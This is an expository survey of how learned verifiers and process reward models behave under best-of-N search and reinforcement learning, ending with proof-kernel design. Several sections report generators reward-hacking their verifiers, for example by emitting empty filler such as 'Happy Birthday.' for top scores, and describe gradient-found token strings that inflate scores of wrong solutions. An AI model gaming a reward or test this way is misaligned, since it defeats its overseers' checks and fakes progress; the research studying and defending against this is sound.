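The formula describes a single problem, but any real collection mixes easy problems with hard ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 27% of its attempts right on 128 competition problems. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. Iyengar found that they did so only 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

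A search that stops at the first acceptance finishes the easy problems early, mostly with right answers. It continues on the hard problems, so late acceptances come from the lower rows of the first table.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the harm this does in programming. Their verifier was the short test suite of HumanEval, a benchmark of small programming tasks, and they used the much longer suite of HumanEval+ to decide whether a program was correct. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the short tests lost points, and finding no program that passed them scored zero. When a wrong program lost four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even with no penalty for computing time. When the penalty for a wrong program was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

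The limit is low because, if an accepted program is right with probability *q*, accepting it is worth *q* − 4(1 − *q*) points on average, which is positive only when *q* is above 80%. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, *q* is above 80% for a problem with *p* = 0.5 but not for one with *p* = 0.2.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that a weak model can't always match a strong one by making more attempts. For several models, programs that passed the tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could close the gap with the same tests.

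Stronger generators do have one disadvantage. Iyengar found that wrong programs from GPT-4o passed the short tests 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for wrong programs from the much weaker Vicuna-7B. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false positives, because they count wrong programs as a share of those that passed, while Iyengar counts passes as a share of the wrong programs. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time, the weak one is right 10% of the time, and every right program passes (all invented figures). Then 97% of the strong model's accepted programs are right, compared with 88% of the weak model's. Still, a developer who changes the generator has to measure *f* again.

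### Taking the highest score

Best-of-*N* has no pass mark. As *N* grows, the winning candidate comes from an ever thinner slice at the top of the score range, so the result depends on how reliable the verifier is in that slice. Suppose that a verifier gives only three scores (the numbers are invented):

| Score | Right candidates | Wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 74.9% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 5% |
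| 1.0 | 0% | 0.1% |

One candidate in a thousand is a fluke, a wrong solution with some feature that earns it a perfect score. Iyengar's formula for this kind of selection gives the chance that best-of-*N* returns a right solution:

| *N* | 1 | 4 | 25 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 47% | 73% | 68% | 28% |

With 25 candidates, the search almost always finds one that scores 0.9 and rarely finds a fluke. With 1,000, it finds at least one fluke 63% of the time, and then selects a fluke. A developer who tested this verifier on 200 candidates would most likely see no flukes.

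On a single problem, the accuracy of sampling until a candidate passes levels off at the average reliability of accepted candidates. The accuracy of best-of-*N* moves towards the reliability of the highest-scoring candidates, which may be better or worse than that average. Iyengar found both cases with real verifiers. On MATH-500, the answer scored highest by Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, was right 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for choosing among answers that language-model judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Weaver's highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, less than the 46–49% from a single call to a judge.

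### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what determines the outcome at very high scores. It writes the score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true quality of a response and *X* is the verifier's error. The error distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an error above *x* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as *x* grows, and a *light tail* otherwise.

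Suppose first that quality and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses that score 8 then have an average quality of 4 and an average error of 4. Higher-scoring responses are still better on average, but only half of any increase in score comes from quality.

Now suppose quality has the same distribution as before, but the error has a heavy tail and exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1. An error above 20 occurs once in 400 responses, while a quality above even 10 has a probability of less than 1 in 10²³. Almost every response that scores over 20 therefore does so because of its error, and its quality is about average.

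Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results for responses that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a light enough tail, expected quality rises without limit as the threshold rises, provided that quality has no upper limit. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of quality, expected quality falls back to the generator's average. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

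Light-tailed errors aren't enough if they depend on quality, as one of their counterexamples shows. Quality again follows a bell curve, and the verifier is exact except on responses within one standard deviation of average quality, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go to mediocre responses, so expected quality at the top of the score range falls back to the average. A learned verifier that is accurate on familiar arguments and erratic on unfamiliar ones could fail in a similar way.

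The comparison these theorems make among the highest scores also applies to checking reasoning. Best-of-*N* fails when wrong candidates outnumber right ones there, as the flukes do in the example. The theorems don't apply exactly, because a PRM's score can't exceed 1 and a proof is either right or wrong.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models for chat, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The models' scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's results on random text were ambiguous. The researchers take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but doubt that the errors are independent of quality.

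### The overoptimisation curve

To compare best-of-*N* with other ways of pursuing a high score, researchers measure how far selection moves the output from what the generator normally produces. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Selection changes each response's probability by some factor, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses.

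Best-of-*N* makes a response that outscores a share *u* of the generator's output *N* × *u*ᴺ⁻¹ times likelier. Averaging the logarithm of this gives

*K* = log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

If some responses tie, the true divergence is smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. It gives 0.64 for *N* = 4, 1.84 for *N* = 16 and 8.01 for *N* = 8,192. Once *N* is large, doubling the number of candidates adds only about 0.69.

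The classic experiment is that of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. They then searched or trained for a high proxy score and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. For best-of-*N*, with *d* = √*K*, the curve that fitted was

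gain in gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

*α* describes the early improvement and *β* the damage from overoptimisation. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that value, where the divergence is four times as large. Reinforcement learning also led to overoptimisation, but it needed more divergence than best-of-*N* both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so the same *K* doesn't imply the same risk for both methods.

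Kwa and colleagues point out that independent, light-tailed errors would not produce such a decline. They think dependence is the most likely explanation, meaning that the features that earn a response undeserved points also make it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how the peak depends on the verifier's training data. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the search covered up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest gold score across all values of *N* grew roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If that law held exactly, with no constant term, increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 would raise the peak gain by only about 40%.

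The slow growth is better established than its exact form. For the smallest proxy without label noise, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log *M* explained 99.0%, although tests on the larger proxies did favour the square root. Under the theory, *K* should also grow in step with log *M*. Since *K* is close to log *N* − 1, the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the data. The gold standard in these experiments was itself a learned model, so they measure how two learned models diverge and provide only indirect evidence about wrong proofs.

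Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall without assuming any particular error distribution. Let *ε* be the verifier's root-mean-square error on the generator's usual output. Best-of-*N* can make a response at most *N* times likelier, so the mean squared error on selected responses can be as large as *Nε*², and the typical error as large as *ε*√*N*. The shortfall from a good target is then at most roughly

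*C*/*N* + *ε*√*N*

where *C* is large if the generator rarely produces responses as good as the target's. (This leaves out constants and a logarithmic factor, and puts rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.) The first term shrinks with more search and the second grows. With *C* = 10 and *ε* = 0.01, the bound is about 1.03 at *N* = 10, falls to 0.19 near *N* = 160, and is back to 1 at *N* = 10,000. An upper bound alone wouldn't prove that long searches do harm, but Huang and colleagues also construct problems where the loss really does grow with √*N*. They saw the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where accuracy under best-of-*N* rose and then fell as *N* increased.

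### When the verifier prunes the search

A beam search can discard a correct solution before it is complete. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested whether guided search keeps its advantage as the search grows. They used two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They used two types of verifier, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data and an outcome value model, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from an unfinished solution.

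The experiment compared keeping *b* partial solutions in a beam search with sampling *b* complete solutions, for *b* from 1 to 32. A problem counted as solved if any of the *b* solutions was right.

| Verifier and benchmark | Where repeated sampling has overtaken | Guided search compared with repeated sampling at 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, MATH | 4 samples | about 20 points lower |
| PRM, GSM8K | 16 samples | about 5 points lower |

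With a single sample, PRM-guided search was more than 20 points ahead on GSM8K. At 32 samples, the value model was about 10 points behind on GSM8K, and the PRM was nearly 30 points behind on MATH. The beam search fell behind even though it used more compute, generating eight candidate steps for each one it kept.

Pruning caused most of the failures. In 77–89% of the failed searches with the value model, the generator had produced a partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but at some step the verifier ranked all such solutions too low to be kept. The deficit was generally larger on harder problems. It also grew when the verifier's training data included no problems at the tested difficulty. On the second-hardest level of MATH, the value model's deficit at 32 samples rose from 19.3 to 25.8 points.

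Counting a problem as solved when any sampled solution is right overstates how well repeated sampling works if nothing can identify the right solution. This measure is the natural one when a proof checker makes the final choice. In that setting, sampling with a learned guide may find fewer proofs than sampling without one when the number of samples is large.

In tests that score a single final answer, the verifier can determine which search method does better. Song and colleagues ran tree-search experiments in which Llama-3.1-8B answered MATH-500 problems using 4 to 256 candidates. With the Math-Shepherd PRM, beam search averaged 55.4% and best-of-*N* 61.0%. With a newer Qwen PRM, beam search led by 68.7% to 66.1%.

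### Which remedies help?

**Pessimism.** Huang and colleagues replace the rule "take the highest score" with a weighted random draw. Their method samples *N* responses and uses them to set a cut-off *λ*. A response with score *r* gets the weight (*r* − *λ*)/*β*, or zero if *r* is below *λ*, and *λ* is chosen so that the weights average 1. The method then returns a response with probability proportional to its weight. The setting *β* controls how cautious the method is.

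In the example with flukes, *β* = 0.1 gives *λ* ≈ 0.40, so candidates that score 0.9 get a weight of 4.97 and flukes get 5.97. Each fluke is only slightly more likely to be chosen than each candidate that scores 0.9, and those candidates are 200 times as common. With a very large sample, the method returns a right solution about 75% of the time, whereas best-of-*N* almost always returns a fluke. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed *β*, the method's performance never falls below a guaranteed level as *N* grows. On GSM8K, its accuracy held up where best-of-*N*'s fell.

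Choosing *β* is difficult because the ideal value depends on *C* and *ε*, which a developer usually doesn't know. If *β* is 0.0001 or lower in the example, all the weight goes to the flukes.

**Uncertainty-aware search.** To test their method, which re-scores unstable steps with random parts of the PRM switched off, Song and colleagues removed the uncertainty estimates and left the rest of the search in place:

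| Generator and PRM | MATH-500 without | MATH-500 with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen PRM | 85.6% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math-Shepherd PRM | 80.4% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Math-Shepherd PRM | 57.7% | 64.5% |

The gain was largest where accuracy was lowest. The extra scoring adds fairly little time, since generating one step took about as long as 18 evaluations. But the theory behind the method requires the errors to average out over repeated evaluations. If every version of the PRM overrates the same wrong step, their scores agree and the method cannot detect the error.

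Yu and colleagues tried relying less on the value model's ranking by choosing the next steps at random, favoring those with high scores, instead of always keeping the top few. This raised the chance of keeping a workable partial solution by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points per selection. On MATH, choosing almost uniformly at random helped most, which suggests that the value model's rankings weren't very useful there. They measured single selections, so the effect on complete searches may differ.

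Adding verifiers and taking a majority vote helps if the judges make different mistakes. According to Iyengar, voting lowers the ceiling exactly when it raises *f* by a larger factor than *t*. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised *f* from 0.507 to 0.534 (5.2%) and *t* from 0.931 to 0.955 (2.6%). A third of the wrong answers had passed at least six of the eight available judges, so voting mostly accepted them too. The measured effect on success was close to zero.

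The judges' disagreements were more useful on GPQA, where voting cut *f* by a quarter and raised *t* by 7%. This added 4.8 percentage points of success with 64 candidates. Averaging the scores of several reward models mitigates reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, according to research that Aouad and colleagues cite.

With a pass/fail verifier, stopping the search at the first candidate it accepts does not reduce accuracy, because candidates accepted later for the same problem are no more likely to be right. Iyengar found that stopping there saved 5–25% of the computing budget on a set of programming-contest problems. Using the saved computation on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

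For best-of-*N*, early stopping means choosing *N* near the peak of the curve. Huang and colleagues warn that the peak may be impossible to know in practice, especially for an individual prompt. A developer can estimate a setting that works well on average from a sample of problems with known answers, as Iyengar does, but the setting has to suit the number of attempts. When a software agent had only one attempt at each task, requiring a verifier score of at least 0.5 lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct solutions and the agent could not try again. Iyengar's method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

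## What happens when a model is trained against a learned verifier?

Best-of-*N* makes a response at most *N* times as likely, and it leaves the generator unchanged. Training has no such limit because each update starts from the generator the previous update produced, and the effects multiply.

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the generator writes a group of responses, often eight, and the verifier scores them. A response's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

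Suppose a generator can't solve a problem, so all its responses are wrong. In this invented example, the verifier accepts 2% of ordinary wrong responses, but one response in a thousand has an unusual feature that always gets the response accepted. A test of this verifier would find a false acceptance rate of about 2.1%. If each training update multiplies the odds that a response has this feature by 1.1, then after 100 updates about 93% of responses have it, and the false acceptance rate is also about 93%. The verifier hasn't changed, but the test measured its accuracy on the original generator's responses, and the trained generator produces different ones.

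*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that standard tests of PRMs don't directly measure how a fixed PRM behaves when someone optimises solutions against its score.

### Which weakness does training find?

A generator can learn only from responses it writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this fact to predict exploitation before training started. Their verifiers were language models that compared an answer with a reference, and some accepted worthless answers such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each such pattern, the researchers measured how often the generator produced it and how often the verifier accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the number of responses per update gives the pattern's *exposure*, the expected number of undeserved rewards per update.

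The generator exploited the verifier in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but was the pattern that the verifier accepted most often in only six. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the generator would exploit it. The generator exploited a verifier with 97.9% balanced accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited another with 93.3% in only one run of three.

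The generator, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of them. In the three control runs without such examples, no exploitation appeared within 300 updates. A known weakness may therefore do no harm if the generator almost never triggers it, at least in short training runs.

### Three levels of pressure on a PRM

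*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of open PRM under increasing pressure. The Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the last step's score is used as the score for the whole solution. The Qwen PRM, with 7 billion parameters, locates the first wrong step, so the lowest step score is used.

The mildest test edited existing solutions without any optimisation. Rephrasing, padding, shortening or reordering the text of a correct solution changed the average score of either 7-billion-parameter PRM by at most 0.04, as it should. Edits that broke the logic had uneven effects. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.78 on average but the Skywork PRM's by only 0.15. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, the average drops were just 0.32 and 0.20.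 (The paper's text and its summary table disagree about which PRM handled this case better.)

The next test used the PRM's internal gradients to search for strings of tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution. The solutions were attempts at problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students. The researchers optimised each string on eight attempts from 2024 and then tried it on eight from 2025:

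| PRM | 2024, no string | 2024, 100 tokens | 2025, no string | 2025, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The smallest PRM gave almost the maximum score to wrong solutions that ended in a string of connectives and formatting. The attack mostly failed against the larger Skywork PRM and failed against the Qwen PRM. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the minimum rule, because raising one step's score doesn't help if another step's score stays low.

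For the final test, they used GRPO to train a generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the AIME 2024 problems, with the PRM's score as the only reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 as the generator learned to write elaborate but flawed mathematics. Accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the year's 30 AIME problems.

With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The generator answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence makes no mathematical claim, so a PRM that looks for the first error finds nothing to penalize. The PRM that had best resisted the token attack was also the fastest to fail in training.

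#### How much of the reward was style?

To find out what the Skywork-trained generator had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased, keeping the mathematics the same. The average scores were:

- 0.246 for solutions from the original generator
- 0.641 for solutions from the trained generator
- 0.472 for the trained generator's solutions after rephrasing

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing the solutions lowered it to 0.472, removing 0.169, or 43%, of the gain. The researchers attribute that 43% to style and the other 57% to content. The content share doesn't mean the reasoning improved, since accuracy hardly moved during training and a rephrased solution keeps the same impressive-looking but wrong calculations. The 43% is also uncertain, because nobody knows how much rephrasing lowers the score the smaller Skywork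 PRM gives an ordinary solution. The earlier rephrasing test covered only the larger one.

In the mildest test, rephrasing ordinary solutions barely affected their PRM scores, but wording affected the scores a great deal after training had pushed the generator towards whatever wording the PRM scored highly.

#### Do larger generators behave the same way?

AIME problems are far too hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter generator. It almost never writes a correct solution, so it has almost no chance to learn that correct solutions score well. A stronger generator would have that chance, so the 3–4% accuracy is weak evidence of how it would perform.

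Results for generators with 7 billion parameters are mixed. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained two sizes of generator on the Qwen PRM's scores alone. The 1.5-billion-parameter generator reached 31% accuracy on grade-school problems, compared with 71% when trained on exact answer checks. The 7-billion-parameter generator reached 92% with either method, but training adjusted only a small set of parameters added to it, which may have limited how much it could change.

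*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* found the opposite order. A 7-billion-parameter generator trained against a PRM built from human step labels collapsed in fewer than 50 updates, while a 1.5-billion-parameter one lasted several hundred. A larger generator can therefore exploit a PRM too, possibly faster. All of these experiments used generators much smaller than today's leading models.

The same study trained generators against its own PRM, which had learned without human labels. The two PRMs were about equally good at choosing the best of eight solutions, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%. Yet the two generators specialised in mathematics completed training against the unsupervised PRM with no sign of exploiting it, though a general-purpose generator did exploit it. The researchers couldn't fully explain the difference between the PRMs, which makes it hard to predict from a PRM's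 search results whether generators will exploit it in training.

### From the sum to the minimum

Developers also have to decide how to turn a PRM's step scores into rewards. Reinforcement learning traditionally credits an action with the sum of all later rewards. If every acceptable step has a positive score, adding acceptable steps raises the sum even when they don't help.

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes for this padding. *Clip* lowers the scores so that most steps earn zero and only poor ones earn a negative reward. *Delta* rewards the difference between adjacent scores, so the middle terms cancel in the sum and extra steps can't raise the total without limit.

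Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that summing does further damage and proposed a method called PURE, which uses the minimum instead. Let *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ be the step scores, and let step *w* have the lowest. The two rules give step *t* the following credit:

- sum: *r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*ₙ
- minimum: *r*_w if *t* ≤ *w*, and 0 if *t* > *w*

The minimum rule matches a common way of scoring whole solutions in a search. It sets a solution's value to the score of its worst step, penalizes the steps leading up to that step as well, and ignores the steps after it. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation that gives low scores much more weight than high ones.

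Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a real nine-step response whose final answer was wrong. The first three steps only planned the solution, and the first error came in step 5. Here are some of the steps:

| Step | PRM's score | Credit when summing | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
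| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 7 (another error) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |

Summing the step rewards strongly encourages the planning steps and discourages the attempt to solve the problem, so a generator trained this way learns to plan without ever calculating. PURE discourages every step of the failed response, and the first error most strongly.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. With summed scores, training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum rule, the same starting model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on exact answer checks. Training with the PRM also took only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, which gives developers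 a good reason to want step scores.

But the minimum rule only delayed exploitation. Around update 270, the PRM's reward rose while accuracy fell sharply, and this eventually happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the generator, before the collapse. By the end, the generator's responses were "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. This PRM scores each step from the question and the earlier steps, so its score for a harmless opening can't depend on whether a solution follows. As with the Qwen PRM, the lowest score in an empty response can be high.

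Another failure came from a different part of the training formula, the baseline that rewards are compared with. One way of calculating it disadvantaged responses with more steps. A program split responses into steps at blank lines, so the generator stopped writing blank lines and put everything in one step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to score.

When Cheng and colleagues added an independent check by supplying exact answers for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems, training stayed stable and the average benchmark score rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of the gain over the PRM alone came from one benchmark, but combining the PRM with exact answers also worked best with two other generators, by 2 to 3 points.

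Even this mixture failed when the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. At update 361, long, highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from responses that a program flagged as repetitive didn't help much, because the generator repeated itself in near-synonyms that the program couldn't detect.

### Using the PRM only when the answer check gives no signal

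With exact answer checks, a generator learns nothing from a problem when all the responses in a group are wrong, because they all get the same reward and every advantage is zero. If each response has a 5% chance of being right, a group of eight will be all wrong 66% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that, before training, their smaller generator produced all-wrong groups on 46% of the problems in the MATH dataset and 83% of those in a harder collection.

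Their method, VeriGate, uses the PRM only for groups in which every answer is wrong. Each step in such a group gets the sum of its own PRM score and those of the later steps, and training compares these sums across the group. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the answer check alone determines the rewards. If all the answers are right, there is nothing to correct.

The table gives the mean accuracy over the study's six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores:

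| Training reward | 1.5B generator | 7B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answers only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| PRM only, step scores multiplied | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| PRM with multiplied scores, only for all-wrong groups | 26.7% | – |
| VeriGate's step rewards, on every problem | 21.7% | – |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Restricting the PRM to all-wrong groups made the biggest difference, changing the reward from very harmful to slightly helpful. VeriGate's overall gains were modest, at 3.0 and 1.6 points in absolute terms. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative changes, and they come mostly from large relative gains on benchmarks with low scores. A corrected version of GRPO that uses no PRM reached 26.6% with the smaller generator.

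The researchers prove that VeriGate is unaffected by any trick that shifts or rescales all the PRM's rewards for a problem equally, because such changes cancel out when training compares responses within the group. The generator could still gain from padding, because adding steps with positive scores raises a response's own sums but not those of its competitors. VeriGate also relies on the PRM where it is least reliable, since all-wrong groups are the hardest problems, where Agrawal and colleagues found the PRM's scores least in line with correctness. It limits the damage by leaving the other problems to the answer check.

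To see whether the generator had merely adapted to one PRM, they also scored its responses with a second PRM, from *Math-Shepherd*, that was not used in training. After training on multiplied Qwen scores, the generator's responses averaged 0.51 on the Qwen PRM and 0.03 on the second PRM. After training with VeriGate, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. A large gap between the two scores is a useful warning of exploitation, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness, since fewer than 2% of the answers were right after either kind of training.

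### Training the PRM against an adversary

The methods above take the PRM as given and protect the training process. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) tries to improve the PRM by training it against a second model. The second model takes a correct step from a reference solution and rewrites it. It earns +1 for a wrong step that the PRM accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the PRM catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM earns +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each incorrect one. The two models take turns, with five updates each.

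Half of the PRM's training examples are correct steps, and the rest are wrong steps from current and earlier versions of the adversary, so that the PRM can still detect old errors. A separate program identifies the wrong steps by comparing them with the reference, using checks including symbolic algebra and numerical tests.

The errors became subtler as training went on. In a problem about rolling a die twice, the adversary at first miscounted the odd numbers. Later it correctly calculated the chances of success after an odd first roll (2/6) and an even one (1/6), but gave them equal weight and got 1/4. On this die, an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is 2/9.

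The study reports that searches guided by the resulting PRM scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher than searches guided by the best PRM trained in other ways. The gain is about 2.3 points if the five benchmarks are weighted equally. A 12-billion-parameter generator scored 86.8% on MATH-500 when trained with the new PRM as its reward, 83.0% with the other PRM, and 80.0% with answer checks alone.

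These results don't establish that the PRM can withstand a generator trained to exploit it. The reward in the training test also included a check of the final answer, and the study doesn't report whether the PRM's score and accuracy diverged. The adversary produced only a narrow range of errors, because each rewritten step had to stay close to the reference, between half and twice its length. The PRM's training therefore didn't include empty responses or "Happy Birthday." The PRM also kept missing one kind of mathematical error, applying a theorem without checking its conditions. It accepted, for example, the use of a convergence test for alternating series on a series whose signs don't alternate term by term.

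### Conditions that invite exploitation

Strong optimisation is the most basic condition for harm, because a reward that helps at first can become harmful if training keeps optimising for it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) used a mixture of process and outcome rewards to train an AI agent to edit video. After update 30, the process reward continued to rise while the outcome reward fell, and the agent often kept gathering evidence without committing to a result. Lowering the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem.

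A frozen verifier gives the generator a fixed target. Occasional repairs may not be enough, because the generator can move to another weakness or return to an old one. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that a generator had exploited, exploitation of a different pattern began only 10 to 20 updates later than the original had. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), training with a correct reward cut exploitation to 3% of responses. When the faulty reward returned, exploitation took 22 updates to become established again, down from 164 the first time.

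An exploit receives a larger advantage when correct answers are rare. In a group of eight, the only accepted response has an advantage of 2.47, while each of six accepted responses has an advantage of 0.54. An exploit on a hard problem is often the only accepted response. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs, the generator exploited the verifier on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

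Rewards for surface features are dangerous because a lone "{" or a confident tone can earn a reward on every problem, whereas a verifier's mistake about one equation helps only on that problem. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that exploitation increased with the range of problems on which an error worked. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model, so that learning on one couldn't affect another. Two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points, so counting errors isn't enough to estimate the danger.

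Without an independent check, a model that is exploiting its verifier can look like one that is improving, because the reward rises in both cases. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained generators on medical and science questions and used a separate panel of models to judge the results. With a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. A stronger verifier, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, reduced exploitation but didn't end it.

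The independent check doesn't have to cover every response. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a method that audits some responses for correctness and uses the results to correct the training updates. In a test on a language model whose reward was rising as its correctness fell, the correction reversed the trend.

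## How does a small proof kernel make everything else untrusted?

Training a generator against a learned verifier exposes whatever wrong reasoning the verifier accepts. A checker that never accepted an invalid proof would give the generator nothing to exploit, but a modern proof assistant is a large program and almost certainly contains mistakes. Its designers therefore give the final decision to a small kernel that people can examine closely. Bugs in the rest of the program, including the proof-search code, then can't cause it to accept an invalid proof. Two classic designs achieve this separation.

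### The LCF design: only the kernel can create a theorem

In the early 1970s, Robin Milner built a proof checker at Stanford for a system called Logic for Computable Functions (LCF). Paulson (2017) recounts in *Computational Logic* that users had to spell out long runs of obvious steps and that the stored proofs took up too much memory. Its successor, Edinburgh LCF, came with a programming language, ML, in which users could automate the tedious steps. To stop faulty user programs from producing false theorems, Milner made theorems a type of data that only the kernel can create.

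Here is a toy kernel of this kind in OCaml, a modern dialect of ML:

```ocaml
module Kernel : sig
  type thm
  val assume : formula -> thm
  val conj   : thm -> thm -> thm
end = struct
  type thm = Theorem of formula list * formula
  let assume p = Theorem ([p], p)
  let conj (Theorem (g, p)) (Theorem (d, q)) =
    Theorem (g @ d, And (p, q))
end
```

A theorem here is a list of assumptions and a conclusion. `assume` creates the theorem that *p* follows from *p*. `conj` takes a theorem that concludes *p* and another that concludes *q*, and returns one that concludes "*p* and *q*" under the assumptions of both. The lines between `sig` and the first `end` list everything that code outside the kernel may use, and `Theorem` is not on the list, so a user's program containing `Theorem ([], Falsehood)` doesn't compile. A user's program can call `assume` and `conj` any number of times, in any order,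 and every theorem it gets back follows from the rules.

A real kernel needs only a few more rules. HOL Light, a descendant of Edinburgh LCF, has ten primitive rules, according to the overview *HOL Light*.

Users usually work backwards from the statement they want. A program called a *tactic* replaces the goal "*p* and *q*" with two smaller goals, *p* and *q*. Programmers therefore write each rule twice, once as a kernel function and once as a tactic. Paulson points out that a faulty tactic can leave users without the theorem they thought they had proved, while a faulty kernel function can produce a false theorem.

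Since a value of type `thm` is evidence that someone derived the theorem, the system can discard the proof. This mattered on the computers of the time because "large proofs tended to clog up the working space", according to the Edinburgh LCF manual, quoted in *50 years of proof assistants* (2025). But unless the kernel also records its steps, a second program cannot recheck the proof.

### The proof-term design: anyone can write a certificate

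Lean keeps the proof as a term, which any tool may build and a small program then checks from beginning to end. A proof assistant that works this way satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. *Type Checking in Lean 4* quotes Adam Chlipala's definition, which allows the search for a proof to use "complicated and extensible procedures" as long as it produces a proof term in a small kernel language. A reader can then believe the result without worrying about possible bugs in the search.

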